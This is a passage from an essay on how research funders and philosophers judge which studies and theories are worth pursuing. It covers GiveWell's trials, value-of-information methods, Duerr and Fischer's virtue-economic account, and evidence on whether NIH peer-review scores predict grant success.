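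Two of the trials did lead to large changes in funding. The charity New Incentives makes small payments to Nigerian parents who have their children vaccinated, and GiveWell gave $4 million for a trial of these payments in the areas around 167 clinics. The effect on the share of children fully vaccinated was 1.7 times GiveWell's previous best guess, and more than $100 million in further grants followed.

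The other trial tested No Lean Season, which encouraged poor rural workers to migrate for work in the hungry months before harvest. In earlier trials, the programme had raised migration by 22 to 40 percentage points. The new trial, to which GiveWell contributed $250,000, found no effect in 2017 and an increase of 12 points in 2018. GiveWell's estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness fell by about half, below its threshold for funding. Brown says GiveWell would probably have given the programme $5 million a year without the trial.

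These cases are better evidence than the British one that a funder acts on the results, because GiveWell's later grants changed in the direction the trials indicated. But Brown chose them as illustrations. Checking whether the calculations are accurate would require comparing the predicted and actual effects of every trial GiveWell funded, including those that changed nothing.

### Research or direct aid

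GiveWell's example compares one trial with direct aid. A model from the online forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the uses of money that do the most good, addresses the same choice for a whole budget. Suppose a donor has m dollars. A research project costs c dollars and has a probability p of producing a programme n times as cost-effective as the best existing one. If it fails, the donor spends the remaining money on the existing programme. Each remaining dollar then does 1 + p(n − 1) times as much good on average, so research is worthwhile if

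p · (n − 1) > c / (m − c).

With a budget of $1 billion, a $1 million project roughly breaks even if it has a 1% chance of producing a programme that is 10% better. A chance this small is enough because the improvement would apply to nearly $1 billion of spending.

The full model replaces the single success with a range of possible results. A project probably costs between $250,000 and $2.5 million, and the budget is probably between $100 million and $1 billion. The cost-effectiveness of the new programme follows a normal distribution. Donors switch to the new programme only if it is better than the old one, so they can gain from research even when a typical new programme would be worse. If new programmes are 10% worse on average with a standard deviation of 10%, a project improves the best available option by about 1% on average. If the standard deviation is 20%, the improvement is about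 4%.

The table gives some of the simulated results. The last column shows how many times as much good a dollar of research does as a dollar of direct aid.

| New programme on average, compared with the best existing one | Standard deviation | Chance that it is better | Good done by research, relative to aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 1% | 50% | 0.7 |
| Equally good | 10% | 50% | 6.6 |
| 25% worse | 10% | 0.6% | 0.1 |
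| 25% worse | 20% | 10.6% | 2.4 |
| 50% worse | 20% | 0.6% | 0.2 |
| 50% worse | 35% | 7.7% | 3.2 |

In the simulations that the model's creators considered most realistic, at least the first 8% of the budget should go to research. But research does anything from a tenth as much good as aid to several times as much, depending on how widely new programmes vary. The creators assumed this variation and acknowledge that data from past projects should replace the assumption. In later simulations from the same project, causes with $100 million or more should at first devote over half their annual spending to research, so the 8% figure is not stable.

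In the model, donors also learn for free how good a new programme is. In practice they would need trials like those GiveWell pays for. One can add the price of the trials to c, but their results will still sometimes be wrong, and donors who switch by mistake lose some of the gain.

Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao reached a lower figure for a different kind of research. They assigned probability distributions to the cost-effectiveness of five charities that GiveWell had rated, then calculated the EVPI of choosing among them. Perfect information would be worth at most 11.3% of the budget. Since real research reduces uncertainty without eliminating it, they suggest spending about a tenth of that, or 1.1% of the budget. Almost all the value came from New Incentives, whose cost-effectiveness was the most uncertain.

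Their figure doesn't contradict the 8%, because better estimates can only help donors choose among existing programmes, while the forum model measures the value of inventing new ones. Brown reports that GiveWell itself directs 10–20% of its funding to research and evaluation.

### Knowledge that changes no decision

Suppose a study would explain why a drug works, but doctors would prescribe the drug in the same way whatever the study found. The study's EVPI for the prescribing decision is zero, even though it might add more to understanding than any of the trials above. Measures of purely epistemic gain would count that added understanding.

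Health economists can reply that they never meant the method for such work. *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* (2020) distinguishes basic and preclinical science from research that informs health spending in the near term, and argues for using these methods on the second kind. This restriction is reasonable, but it means the method can't help a funder decide how much to spend on each kind.

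Another reply is to count later decisions, including decisions about what to study next. The pilot study in the earlier example had value only because researchers could use its result to decide whether to run the main study. Chemists might likewise use an explanation of how one drug works to choose which drug to try next. The calculation requires a list of those later decisions and the probability that the explanation would change each one. A laboratory can attempt this for its next few experiments, but hardly for uses decades away.

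The method leaves out other benefits too. *A pilot study to prospectively estimate the health and economic return* (Tuffaha and Birch, 2022) notes that its version does not cover researcher training or improvements in equity. It suggests reporting these alongside the financial result, or scoring every benefit and adding up the scores with agreed weights. Choosing the weights takes the same kind of judgement as setting an exchange rate between gain and cost.

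### Rare diseases and chosen inputs

The value of a study grows in proportion to the number of people it affects. If the treatment in the first example were for a disease with 5,000 patients instead of 10,000, the trial would yield £0.68 million and would not justify spending £1 million, although each patient would gain just as much from it. A funder that used only this measure would tend to neglect people with rare diseases.

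Tuffaha and Birch mention equity weights as a remedy. If the funder weighted benefits to these patients by 1.5, the trial would yield £1.02 million and just pass. The calculation shows how strongly the funder would have to favour these patients, but not whether doing so is fair.

The result also depends on the model used. The rapid method counts only uncertainty about a trial's main outcome, so it omits the value of learning about rare side effects. Applicants can also choose favourable inputs, such as a long useful life for the evidence. However, Minelli and Baio (2015) argue in *Value of Information* that setting priorities by consensus lacks transparency and may give special interests too much influence. A panel that thinks a trial is important must also assume something about how many patients it would help and for how long. When those assumptions are in a calculation, a critic can change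 one and see whether the trial still passes.

### Results that nobody acts on

A trial improves health only if doctors change what they do. Tuffaha and Birch note that analysts typically assume everybody will adopt the better treatment, though they can adjust for lower uptake. In the first example, suppose doctors who treat half the patients would use the new treatment whatever the trial found. The benefit then halves to £0.68 million, and the trial isn't worth running. The trial needs to influence the treatment of at least 74% of patients to pay for itself.

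Slow uptake can also make a trial look more valuable. If no doctor would use the new treatment without a trial, the trial is compared with a benefit of zero instead of £280 per patient, and it appears to be worth £416 per patient. Only £136 of this comes from the information. The health service could gain the other £280 at once if it could persuade doctors to adopt the treatment on present evidence. Whether to credit the trial with that £280 depends on whether anything cheaper would persuade them.

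Tuffaha and Birch valued ARISE FLUIDS, a trial of treatments for septic shock, using its application for 2.3 million Australian dollars in funding. The usual treatment begins with large volumes of intravenous fluid. The alternative was to give less fluid and start earlier on drugs that raise blood pressure. The applicants expected this to give patients seven more days alive and out of hospital in the first 90, and Tuffaha and Birch calculated a 16% chance that it would bring no improvement.

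They valued the removal of this uncertainty at $66 million and the resulting change in practice at $85 million, for a total of $151 million. They calculated the first figure as if all 80,000 patients over ten years would get whichever treatment was better, but the second as if only 10% would switch. Using 10% for both would reduce the first figure to $6.6 million and the total to about $92 million. That is still about 40 times the cost of the trial, but most of that value comes from persuading hospitals to use a treatment that the evidence already favoured.

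Tuffaha and Birch did this work for the Australian Clinical Trials Alliance, which supports trial networks, not to inform the funder's decision. The trial went ahead with 1,000 adults at 51 hospitals. MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors* reports that outcomes were the same under both treatments. The difference in days alive and out of hospital was 0.0, with a 95% interval from 2.7 days fewer to 2.7 days more.

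The expected $85 million from changing practice therefore did not materialise. But that estimate was an average over possible results, including disappointing ones. If the uncertainty was roughly normal, the chance of a benefit smaller than 2.7 days was just over one in four, based on the original figures.

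## Judging promise by the qualities of theories and experiments

Medical funders can calculate what a trial is worth because they know roughly how many patients it could help and what better health is worth. A physicist deciding whether to spend five years on a new theory of gravity has no comparable figures, but can see how fast work on the theory is progressing and what kind of theory it is. Philosophers have proposed both as signs of promise.

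### The rate of progress

Laudan advised scientists to pursue the theory that is solving new problems fastest. One of his examples was John Dalton's atomic theory. The leading chemical theory of Dalton's time, which had a century of support, held that each element combines more readily with some elements than with others. Dalton's theory had serious problems, but it predicted that substances combine in fixed ratios, which gave chemists a way to work out the relative weights of atoms. A chemist could therefore have good reason to work on Dalton's theory while thinking the older one better supported.

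In *Scientific Promise*, Fischer sees some sense in the rule, because answering old questions in a fast-moving field raises new ones, and a newcomer can hope to find easy problems among them. But following the rule means assuming that recent progress will continue. Particle physicists have found no new fundamental particles since the Higgs boson in 2012, so their recent rate of progress is low, but that doesn't show what a collider would find at energies nobody has reached. The rate also depends on the period chosen. Particle physics looks highly successful if one includes the twentieth century, and Laudan did not say how far back to look.

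Duerr and Fischer add the case of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Research on it flourished for about a decade after 1915, stagnated from about 1925 to 1955, and then revived. If a theory must have a high rate of progress to be worth pursuing, general relativity was not worth pursuing in 1940. Duerr and Fischer reject this conclusion, since a theory can progress slowly only because most scientists are working on something more fashionable.

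Laudan could reply by dividing the rate of progress by the number of researchers. If 5 physicists solve 2 problems a year and 500 physicists in another field solve 50, the larger field progresses 25 times as fast, but each member of the small group solves four times as many problems. This change makes the rule fairer to small groups and turns it into a rough ratio of gain to cost. The rule still gives no guidance on a theory that nobody is working on.

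The example also relies on hindsight, since physicists in 1940 did not know that the theory would revive. To show that the theory was worth pursuing then, one has to point to something they could already see, such as how much it might explain.

### Signs of gain and signs of cost

Duerr and Fischer call their proposal the virtue-economic account. It still compares gain with cost, but replaces numerical estimates with theory virtues, such as accuracy, scope, coherence and simplicity. Most of their list of virtues comes from Thomas Kuhn.

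An idea promises a gain if work on it is likely to produce a theory with these virtues, even if it does not have them yet. Someone deciding whether to accept a theory looks mainly at what it has achieved, while someone deciding whether to pursue it can also consider what it might achieve. For example, in the early twentieth century, Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents had drifted apart could explain with one claim why different continents have similar fossils and why some of their coastlines match. Work on an idea that fails can also produce something useful, such as a better method of calculation.

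The cost is the mental effort an ideal scientist would need. Simplicity, links to established fields and borrowed methods are signs that a project will take little effort. Another is what the philosopher Imre Lakatos called a positive heuristic, a set of hints within a research programme about what to do next. Newton's theory of gravity had a powerful one, which helped astronomers build a series of increasingly refined models of the solar system.

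The ideal scientist knows everything relevant that was known at the time, wants only what science aims at, and chooses the best means of achieving it. Duerr and Fischer give more weight to the opinions of real evaluators who come closer to this ideal, so evaluators need both expertise and impartiality. The two can conflict, because the people who know an approach best have often built their careers on it. Duerr and Fischer think that funding agencies and hiring committees can find referees who are expert and impartial enough, but they offer no evidence for this.

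Finally, the evaluator judges which idea has the best balance of virtues. People who look for the same virtues can still disagree about what a virtue means. For example, Copernicus's system explained the general motions of the planets more simply than Ptolemy's, but it was about equally complicated when astronomers used it to predict exact positions. People can also disagree about how important each virtue is, or whether a theory has it. Einstein and Niels Bohr agreed that quantum mechanics made accurate predictions. Einstein rejected the theory because he thought it lacked coherence and conflicted with the rest of physics, but Bohr denied that it had these faults.

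Simplicity is a sign of both high gain and low cost, which looks like double counting. Duerr and Fischer reply that one virtue can both increase gain and reduce cost. A theory with a strong positive heuristic, for example, may eventually cover more phenomena, which is a gain, and also take less effort to develop, which is a saving. This is a good reply when the two effects are different. But if an evaluator gives a theory extra credit for simplicity because it will be easy to work with, and then also credits it with the six months that this ease will save, the evaluator has counted one saving twice. To avoid this, evaluators would have to list the separate effects of each virtue, which the account does not require.

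### Fitting the weights to examples

Evaluators could choose weights for the virtues arbitrarily or to favour their own projects. To prevent this, Duerr and Fischer require reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. An evaluator has to reconcile the weights with a set of exemplary theories and with general views about science, such as the view that good theories make surprising predictions, and may revise any of the three to do so.

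Suppose an evaluator thinks that simplicity matters more than accuracy, but also regards general relativity as a great improvement on Newton's theory. The equations of general relativity are much more complicated than Newton's, so these beliefs conflict. The evaluator has to give accuracy more weight or stop treating general relativity as exemplary. Its superior accuracy is hard to deny, so the evaluator should change the weights. The evaluator might also revise a general view, for example by replacing the belief that nature is mathematically simple with the weaker claim that simple theories are easier to test.

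Duerr and Fischer don't use numbers, but an invented example can show how much this method decides. The table gives each theory a score out of 10 for accuracy and another for simplicity, and the weights for these two qualities add up to 100%.

| First option (accuracy, simplicity) | Second option (accuracy, simplicity) | First option is better if the weight on accuracy is |
|---|---|---|
| General relativity (9, 3) | Newton's theory (6, 8) | Above 62.5% |
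| An intricate model (8, 2) | A model with few parameters (6, 9) | Above 78% |
| New idea C (8, 3) | New idea D (6, 8) | Above 71% |

An evaluator who prefers general relativity to Newton's theory, but prefers the model with few parameters to the intricate one, must give accuracy a weight between 62.5% and 78%. Two evaluators can agree about both examples and still disagree about which idea to pursue, because one who gives accuracy a weight of 65% would choose idea D, while one who gives it 75% would choose idea C. Both would choose C if its simplicity score were 5 instead of 3, because C would then be better at any weight above 60%.

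Evaluators who start from different examples could reach weights even further apart. But Duerr and Fischer conjecture that their weights would tend to converge, because most evaluators would choose similar examples, such as relativity and the modern synthesis in biology, and would need independent reasons for admiring them, such as their empirical success. In support, they cite work by Samuel Schindler suggesting that scientists disagree about virtues less than some philosophers have claimed.

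Even if evaluators converge, they could all be wrong. Fischer's example of supersymmetry shows how beliefs can support one another without being correct. Naturalness, the principle that a theory should not need extremely fine adjustment, suggested that supersymmetry might be true, and supersymmetry would explain why the Standard Model seemed to violate naturalness. Many physicists took this fit as a further reason to work on supersymmetry. Critics objected that the principle had weak foundations, the theory was unconfirmed, and each was being used to support the other. Fischer concludes that coherence alone does not solve this problem. Weights that cohere with a person's favourite theories and general views could be wrong in the same way.

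### Four explanations of dark energy

Wolf and Duerr used theory virtues to compare four explanations of some puzzling astronomical observations. Certain distant exploding stars are farther away than they should be if general relativity is correct and matter is spread evenly through the universe and consists only of kinds cosmologists already recognise. The usual interpretation is that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and physicists call the cause, whatever it is, "dark energy". Each of the four explanations drops or adds a different assumption.

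| Approach | Proposal | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological constant | Space has a constant built-in tendency to expand | It is the simplest explanation | Nothing explains its tiny value |
| Modified gravity | Gravity follows a different law on large scales | Some versions keep most principles of general relativity | There are endless possible laws |
| Quintessence | An unknown field drives the expansion | Its effect can change over time | Theorists have to choose the field's properties to fit the data |
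| Uneven universe | Large-scale unevenness in matter affects the expansion or how it looks to us | It needs no new kind of matter or law of gravity | The mathematics is very hard |

The cosmological constant coheres with general relativity, whose standard derivations already allow for it. Physicists have also had several unrelated reasons to use it. Before the late 1950s, measurements of the universe's expansion implied that the universe was younger than its oldest stars, and a positive constant could remove the contradiction. In 1987 Steven Weinberg estimated the constant's value from the requirement that the universe allow life, and came within a few orders of magnitude of the value that current data indicate. But when physicists try to explain the constant as the energy of empty space in quantum theory, they get a value that is far too large.

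Some critics call the cosmological constant sterile because it gives theorists little to develop. Wolf and Duerr partly agree, but reply that its simplicity makes tests more informative. The theory leaves little room for minor repairs, so a failed test would probably mean that general relativity needs major changes.

Wolf and Duerr use f(R) gravity as their example of modified gravity. It replaces R, a measure of curvature in general relativity, with a function of R. Matter still responds to gravity in the same way, but the equations are much harder to solve and need more data to yield predictions. Theorists also have to choose the function carefully to reproduce the observed acceleration of the universe's expansion, so the theory gets little credit for the match. Wolf and Duerr think the best reason to study f(R) gravity is its by-products. Because it is a fairly manageable departure from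 general relativity, physicists can use it to learn what any alternative would have to get right.

In this assessment, the free choice of function makes f(R) gravity less simple, less coherent and in need of fine adjustment. Wolf and Duerr acknowledge that these faults are entangled. An evaluator who added them up would count the same freedom against the theory three times.

Wolf and Duerr conclude that none of the four approaches is clearly the most worth pursuing. They recommend testing the standard model of cosmology, which includes the cosmological constant, as severely as possible, while encouraging work on unconventional alternatives. By contrast, they think cosmic inflation, the theory that the early universe went through a burst of extremely rapid expansion, was clearly more worth pursuing than the Big Bang model without it, even when the evidence favoured neither.

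In the dark energy case, the virtues are more useful for deciding what work to do on each approach than for ranking the approaches. They suggest testing the cosmological constant and using f(R) gravity to learn about alternatives, but a department with ten posts can't work out from them how many to give to each approach.

New evidence can also change how promising a theory is when its virtues stay the same. In 2024, results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument differed from the prediction of a cosmological constant by about three standard deviations, a possible sign that dark energy changes over time. This made work on quintessence, which allows for such change, more likely to succeed, although the theory was no simpler or more coherent than before.

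### The virtues of experiments

A theory's promise depends partly on whether anyone can test it well, so Fischer's *Pursuitworthy Experiments* extends the account to experiments. A clear signal, precision, directness and broad sensitivity indicate a high gain. Simplicity and continuity with earlier experiments indicate a low cost.

A signal is clear when researchers can distinguish the effect they are studying from everything else that affects the instrument. They can make it clearer by shielding the experiment from interference, or by measuring the interference separately and subtracting it.

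Precision is how closely repeated measurements agree, so a precise measurement can still be far from the truth. Fischer says that every increase in precision raises the expected gain, but it may raise it only a tiny amount, as in Peirce's example of the engineer and the steel.

An observation is direct when interpreting it requires few theoretical assumptions. An indirect observation may be just as good if the assumptions behind it are well established, so directness matters most when they are doubtful.

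An experiment with broad sensitivity can distinguish many conditions. André-Marie Ampère moved a magnetic needle to many positions around a current-carrying wire, which let him find a general rule for how the needle turns. Broad sensitivity also helps researchers detect things they didn't expect. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported unexplained noise in a radio antenna that could pick up many kinds of radiation. The noise turned out to be the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe. This is good evidence that broad sensitivity can lead to discoveries, but not of how often it does, because versatile instruments that found nothing unexpected get little attention.

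Simple experiments are usually cheaper to build and run. Continuity with earlier experiments lets researchers reuse skills and equipment, which is an argument for building another circular collider at CERN. In *Scientific Promise*, Fischer adds speed and modularity to these qualities. Modularity lets researchers replace or reuse parts of the apparatus.

Fischer also distinguishes simple equipment from simple inference. In 1958 Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl grew bacteria with heavy and light forms of nitrogen and used the mixture of the two in the bacteria's DNA to show how DNA copies itself. People admire the experiment because the conclusion follows directly from the result. Fischer counts simple inference as a gain, because it improves understanding, and simple equipment as a saving. Separating the two helps to avoid double counting, and evaluators could do the same for theories.

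### Different purposes, different weights

Penning traps, which measure the magnetism of a single electron, do very well on this list. Their measurements are precise enough to test a precise prediction of the Standard Model, and their equipment is much simpler than the Large Hadron Collider. But Fischer argues that this does not make the traps more worth pursuing than the collider, because the two do different things. To choose between them, physicists have to judge how much they would learn from high-energy collisions and how much from precise low-energy measurements. The list of virtues is more useful for comparing two designs with the same purpose, such as two proposed colliders.

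An experiment's purpose also affects how much each virtue matters. A hypothesis test should give a clear result, so a clear signal and high precision are especially important. The only purpose of the muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab was to measure the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, which it did with unprecedented precision. Exploratory research, like Ampère's, may have no specific hypothesis to test, so researchers have more reason to give up some precision for broad sensitivity and to choose apparatus they can easily change as they learn.

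Suppose a laboratory can afford only one of two instruments. The first measures a single quantity to one part in a million, and the second measures 50 quantities to one part in a thousand. If a theory predicts a deviation of one part in 100,000 in the single quantity, only the first instrument can test that prediction. If the researchers suspect an effect of about 1% but don't know which quantity it would appear in, the second is the better choice.

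Anything that makes an experiment's result more trustworthy also makes the experiment more worth doing, other things being equal. But some reasons to do an experiment, such as its low cost, are not reasons to believe its result.

### Whether virtues predict success

Theory virtues are often better evidence of how valuable success would be than of how probable it is. A theory that unified all of physics would have enormous explanatory power if it worked, but this doesn't make it likely to work. Duerr and Fischer recognise that evaluators also have to estimate the likelihood of success. This is the hardest quantity to estimate, but their account gives the least guidance on it, leaving it to evaluators' experience and scientific intuition.

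Philosophers disagree about whether a theory's virtues, such as simplicity and explanatory power, are evidence that it is true. John Norton's sceptical chapter *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* grants that scientists openly use such criteria when they assess evidence. Duerr and Fischer count Norton among those who think that these virtues can be eliminated from such assessments. They reply that a virtue need not be evidence of truth to be a reason to work on a theory, as long as it helps researchers achieve the aims of science. For example, a theory that is easy to test helps researchers learn something even if it is false.

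This reply works well for virtues that lower costs. It is less convincing for the claim that promising-looking ideas tend to become good theories. That claim is about what usually happens, but Duerr and Fischer support it mainly with famous successes, such as Darwin's theory of evolution and Einstein's special relativity. To show that virtues predict success, one would also need to know how many ideas looked equally promising at the same stage and failed. Exemplary theories have a similar drawback as a guide to weighting the virtues, because people admire them in their finished form, while an evaluator needs to know what they looked like at the start.

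The usual virtues of theories can also conflict with the need for testable models. King argues that this need has led particle physicists away from beautiful, simple and general theories towards narrow, complicated and ad hoc models. If so, those physicists judged that a good chance of a test was worth the loss of several other virtues.

### How much disagreement to allow

The account lets competent people disagree, and Duerr and Fischer think that some disagreement is appropriate when the evidence is incomplete. They think it is even useful, because it leads researchers to divide their efforts among several approaches. They argue that the account can still contradict prevailing opinion. Their examples include J. Brian Pitts's argument that, until the late 1910s, an alternative to general relativity was more worth pursuing than general relativity itself, and the physicist John Bell's case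 for working on alternatives to standard quantum mechanics.

Duerr and Fischer think Pitts's and Bell's arguments fit the virtue-economic account, though neither Pitts nor Bell used it. Pitts's conclusion also depends on giving moderate weight to simplicity and to agreement with existing theories. A critic who gave them less weight, and whose other judgements were just as coherent, could reject the conclusion. So one can use the account to challenge a prevailing opinion, but perhaps not to show that the people who hold that opinion are unreasonable.

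The same problem arises when Duerr and Fischer combine their account with the pluralism of the philosopher Hasok Chang, who wants scientists to develop several approaches at once. Chang compares pluralism to deciding how many places to set at a table, which doesn't settle whom to invite. Duerr and Fischer say their account can guide that choice, either by admitting every idea above some threshold or by ranking the ideas. But they don't say where the threshold should be, and evaluators who weight the qualities differently will produce different rankings.

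A committee can still find out what its members disagree about. In the invented example, members who prefer idea C and those who prefer idea D may agree on all the scores and disagree only about whether accuracy deserves more than 71% of the weight. They can then look for past choices between theories that would settle that point. If they disagree about the scores, they need better information about C and D, and adjusting the weights will not help.

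## Whether promise can be judged in advance

A committee can agree about the qualities it wants in a theory and still be wrong about which projects will succeed. In a passage that Fischer quotes, Paul Feyerabend wrote that people who demand a guarantee of an idea's performance before pursuing it have the order backwards, because they can get the guarantee "only by means of the very research one wants the guarantee for". Funders who insist on a guarantee will therefore reject every new idea, but without one they seem to have only hope as a basis for choosing.

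Fischer calls this dilemma merely apparent, because reasons for pursuing an idea can be stronger than hope without guaranteeing success. Investors and poker players also make decisions without guarantees. An estimate of expected epistemic gain needs only probabilities that are better than guesses. Researchers have tried to find out whether scientists can supply them by comparing reviewers' scores with later results.

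Pilot studies overcome much of Feyerabend's objection when the first stage of a project is cheap and informative. Fischer also mentions feasibility studies and exploratory data analysis, in which researchers look for patterns in a large data set to find experiments worth doing. But someone still has to choose among hundreds of possible pilots, and some projects, such as a large collider, have no cheap first stage, because a small collider can't show what a large one would find.

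### Outcomes, possibilities and values

Fischer distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty about an experiment. Outcome uncertainty is about which of the foreseen results will occur, and the probabilities in the formula for expected gain represent it. Modal uncertainty is about which results are possible at all, so it affects the list of outcomes. Value uncertainty is about how much a result will be worth, so it affects the gains.

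The formula was designed for outcome uncertainty, so it handles that most easily. Modal uncertainty, about which outcomes are possible, is harder. Penzias and Wilson at first thought that pigeons living in their radio antenna might be contributing to its noise. The noise came from the cosmic microwave background, which nobody had listed among the antenna's possible results, so it had added nothing to any estimate of the antenna's value. Nobody had listed X-rays among the possible results of Wilhelm Röntgen's experiments either. Astronomers discovered pulsars in 1967 partly because their telescope's recorders responded unusually quickly, which let them see a pulsing signal.

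An evaluator can add an entry for "something else" to the list of possible results. Suppose that the foreseen results of a new telescope have an expected gain of 10 units, and that one in 200 telescopes of this kind has made an unforeseen discovery worth 2,000 units. The extra entry is worth 2,000/200 = 10 units, which doubles the telescope's expected gain. This estimate has to come from the record of similar instruments, including those that found nothing unexpected, because nobody can estimate the probability of a specific result they haven't thought of.

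The value of a result can change in two ways. People may learn more about the result itself, as happened when the noise in the antenna became evidence about the early universe. Or they may change the standards they judge it by, sometimes because of the experiment, as they did after Galileo's telescope observations. Fischer compares such cases to what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent. Someone who decides by their present preferences may choose badly by their later ones, which they do not yet know. Scientists run the same risk when they judge an experiment by today's standards.

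Szymon Miłkoś has suggested that scientists publish their private judgements of what is worth pursuing, so that colleagues can examine them. This would expose hunches to criticism sooner, but it would not show which standards will prevail.

Vijay and Arrabito (2026) object that the formula ties every gain to a specific outcome of a specific project, which leaves out the later uses of a resource such as a genome database. When a project's value appears only years later, it is also hard to test whether reviewers can predict that value. Someone who checked after five years might conclude that the reviewers who backed the database had been wrong.

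### Shaw's case for treating proposals as equal

Jamie Shaw (2022) extended Feyerabend's doubts, arguing that funders have no good reason to prefer one long-term proposal to another. On Shaw's account, reviewers judge a proposal by the theories and methods that scientists accept now, so they must expect these to stay much the same during the research, but theories and methods often change. For example, the philosopher Derek Turner predicted that nobody would ever know what colour the dinosaurs were, and then palaeontologists found traces of pigment-bearing structures in fossils.

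The next premise is about how well reviewers have predicted success. Shaw draws on studies that compare review scores with later success, measured by citations or use in policy. According to Shaw, the scores predict success fairly well for up to about five years and very poorly after that.

Shaw then divides research by whether it has a deadline. Urgent science, such as developing a vaccine during a pandemic, has to produce results by a certain time. "Luxury science" has no deadline because nobody expects a practical application. Shaw's example is an experimental test of Hawking radiation, the faint radiation that black holes should emit. Such research may take decades to produce results, and reviewers can't predict anything nearly that far ahead.

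Shaw concludes that if reviewers cannot tell which luxury projects will succeed, "we can treat all research proposals as equally viable forerunners of success", and choosing among them is a matter of taste. Shaw therefore favours funding luxury science by lottery, with at most an initial screening.

If long delays can break up a research community, as Fischer argues, then luxury science has deadlines too. Fischer expects these deadlines to create a demand for criteria for choosing projects. But that demand doesn't show that anyone has criteria that work, because having good reason to want an answer within ten years doesn't help a physicist predict which project will provide it.

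In a stronger reply, Fischer agrees that basic research is harder to predict, but because it seldom responds to a well-defined need, not because it takes longer. A well-defined need would let researchers plan the work in steps and evaluate each one. The Human Genome Project supports this explanation. *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* (Franzoni and Stephan, 2021) recounts that the project began in 1990 with the aim of reading the three billion base pairs of human DNA within 15 years. Existing techniques guaranteed that it would eventually succeed, and only the time and cost were in doubt. A working draft was ready within ten years. The forecast was sound even though it reached far beyond five years, but reviewers could hardly have predicted everything that biologists would do with the sequence.

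Shaw's conclusion also goes further than the premises allow. Not knowing whether proposals will succeed makes them equally promising only if nothing else distinguishes them. Two proposals with the same unknown chance of success can differ greatly in cost, in which case a funder should prefer the cheaper one. They can also differ in how much they would explain if they succeeded.

### What review scores predict

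Much of the evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Its reviewers give each application a percentile score, with 0 the best and 100 the worst. Li and Agha (2015) compared these scores with the results of 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) led to 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer patents.

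Li and Agha controlled for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution, and compared applications that the same committee reviewed in the same year. The reviewers seem to have seen something in the proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better. They chose this range because the NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores, so reviewers' decisions matter most within it. The scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

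*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reconciles the two studies by suggesting that reviewers can recognise the top 2% of applications and the weak ones, but cannot rank those between the top 2% and the top 20%. Funders usually have to set the cutoff between 10% and 20%. The review adds that agreement about the top 2% may partly reflect the Matthew effect, the tendency for scientists to receive more credit because they are already well known.

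The scores may be more useful than the figure of 1% suggests. In the same reanalysis, each additional percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations on average. Grants with a score of 15 would therefore earn about 96 fewer citations than grants with a score of 5, while the median grant earned 128. The scores explain so little of the variation because citations differ widely among grants with the same score, with a standard deviation of about 600. Fang and colleagues also found no significant difference between neighbouring scores, except among the very best. But with so much variation and only about 5,000 grants at each score, a gap of ten citations would be hard to detect.

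So a score barely predicts how one grant will turn out, but scores could still help an agency that awards thousands and wants a high average. How much they help depends on what produced the slope. The best few scores account for some of it. Fang and colleagues suggest another cause, which they could not adjust for. Citations per paper rose over the years while the NIH became more selective, so later grants had both better scores and more citations without any foresight by reviewers. Li and Agha avoid this problem by comparing grants within the same year, but most of the recent dispute is about the narrower range.

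### Missing projects and misleading citations

Neither study could show what the rejected projects would have achieved. Lindner and Nakamura (2015) explain why this matters in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*. The NIH funded 17% of the 39,337 applications they examined from 2007 and 2008, and 97% of the funded applications had scores of 30 or better.

A test looks weaker when one can follow only the people who did well on it. Lindner and Nakamura give an example from pilot training. Scores on an entrance test had a correlation of 0.64 with completing the course, but only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores. The share of the variation that the test explained, which is the square of the correlation, fell from 41% to 3%. Peer review could likewise separate strong applications from weak ones well and still explain almost none of the variation in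 outcomes among the winners.

This is a good defence of peer review as a filter, but it doesn't justify the fine ranking near the cutoff. The funder there is choosing among a narrow range of strong applications, so the weaker correlation applies.

The funded projects also differed from the proposals that reviewers had scored, because NIH staff negotiated changes and cut budgets and timetables, with the largest cuts for the applications with the worst scores. Staff also funded about 15% of the successful applications ahead of others with better scores, presumably because they saw merit that the scores had missed. If the staff's choices and changes were good, the projects would have done better than their scores suggested, and the scores would look less accurate than they were. Fang and colleagues point out that late funding and smaller budgets could have the opposite effect by holding back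 the projects with poor scores, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Citations are a doubtful measure of success. Lindner and Nakamura note that authors often cite a paper because it supports their argument, so striking positive results collect more citations than equally relevant null results. Some papers with over 1,000 citations have reported effects that other researchers could not reproduce. A careful experiment that shows an approach does not work may be valuable but attract little notice. If reviewers and readers both favor fashionable topics, reviewers' scores could predict citations without predicting any gain in knowledge.

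Lindner and Nakamura work for the part of the NIH that runs its peer review, so they have a stake in the question, but their criticisms apply as much to studies favourable to peer review as to unfavourable ones. They say a proper test would require funding projects at random from the whole range of scores. That would mean paying for some proposals that reviewers thought were bad.

### How far reviewers agree

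One can measure whether reviewers agree without waiting for the projects' results. The usual measure is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications rather than from who reviewed them. A reliability of 0.75 counts as good. Earlier studies found much lower figures for a single reviewer, including 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund.

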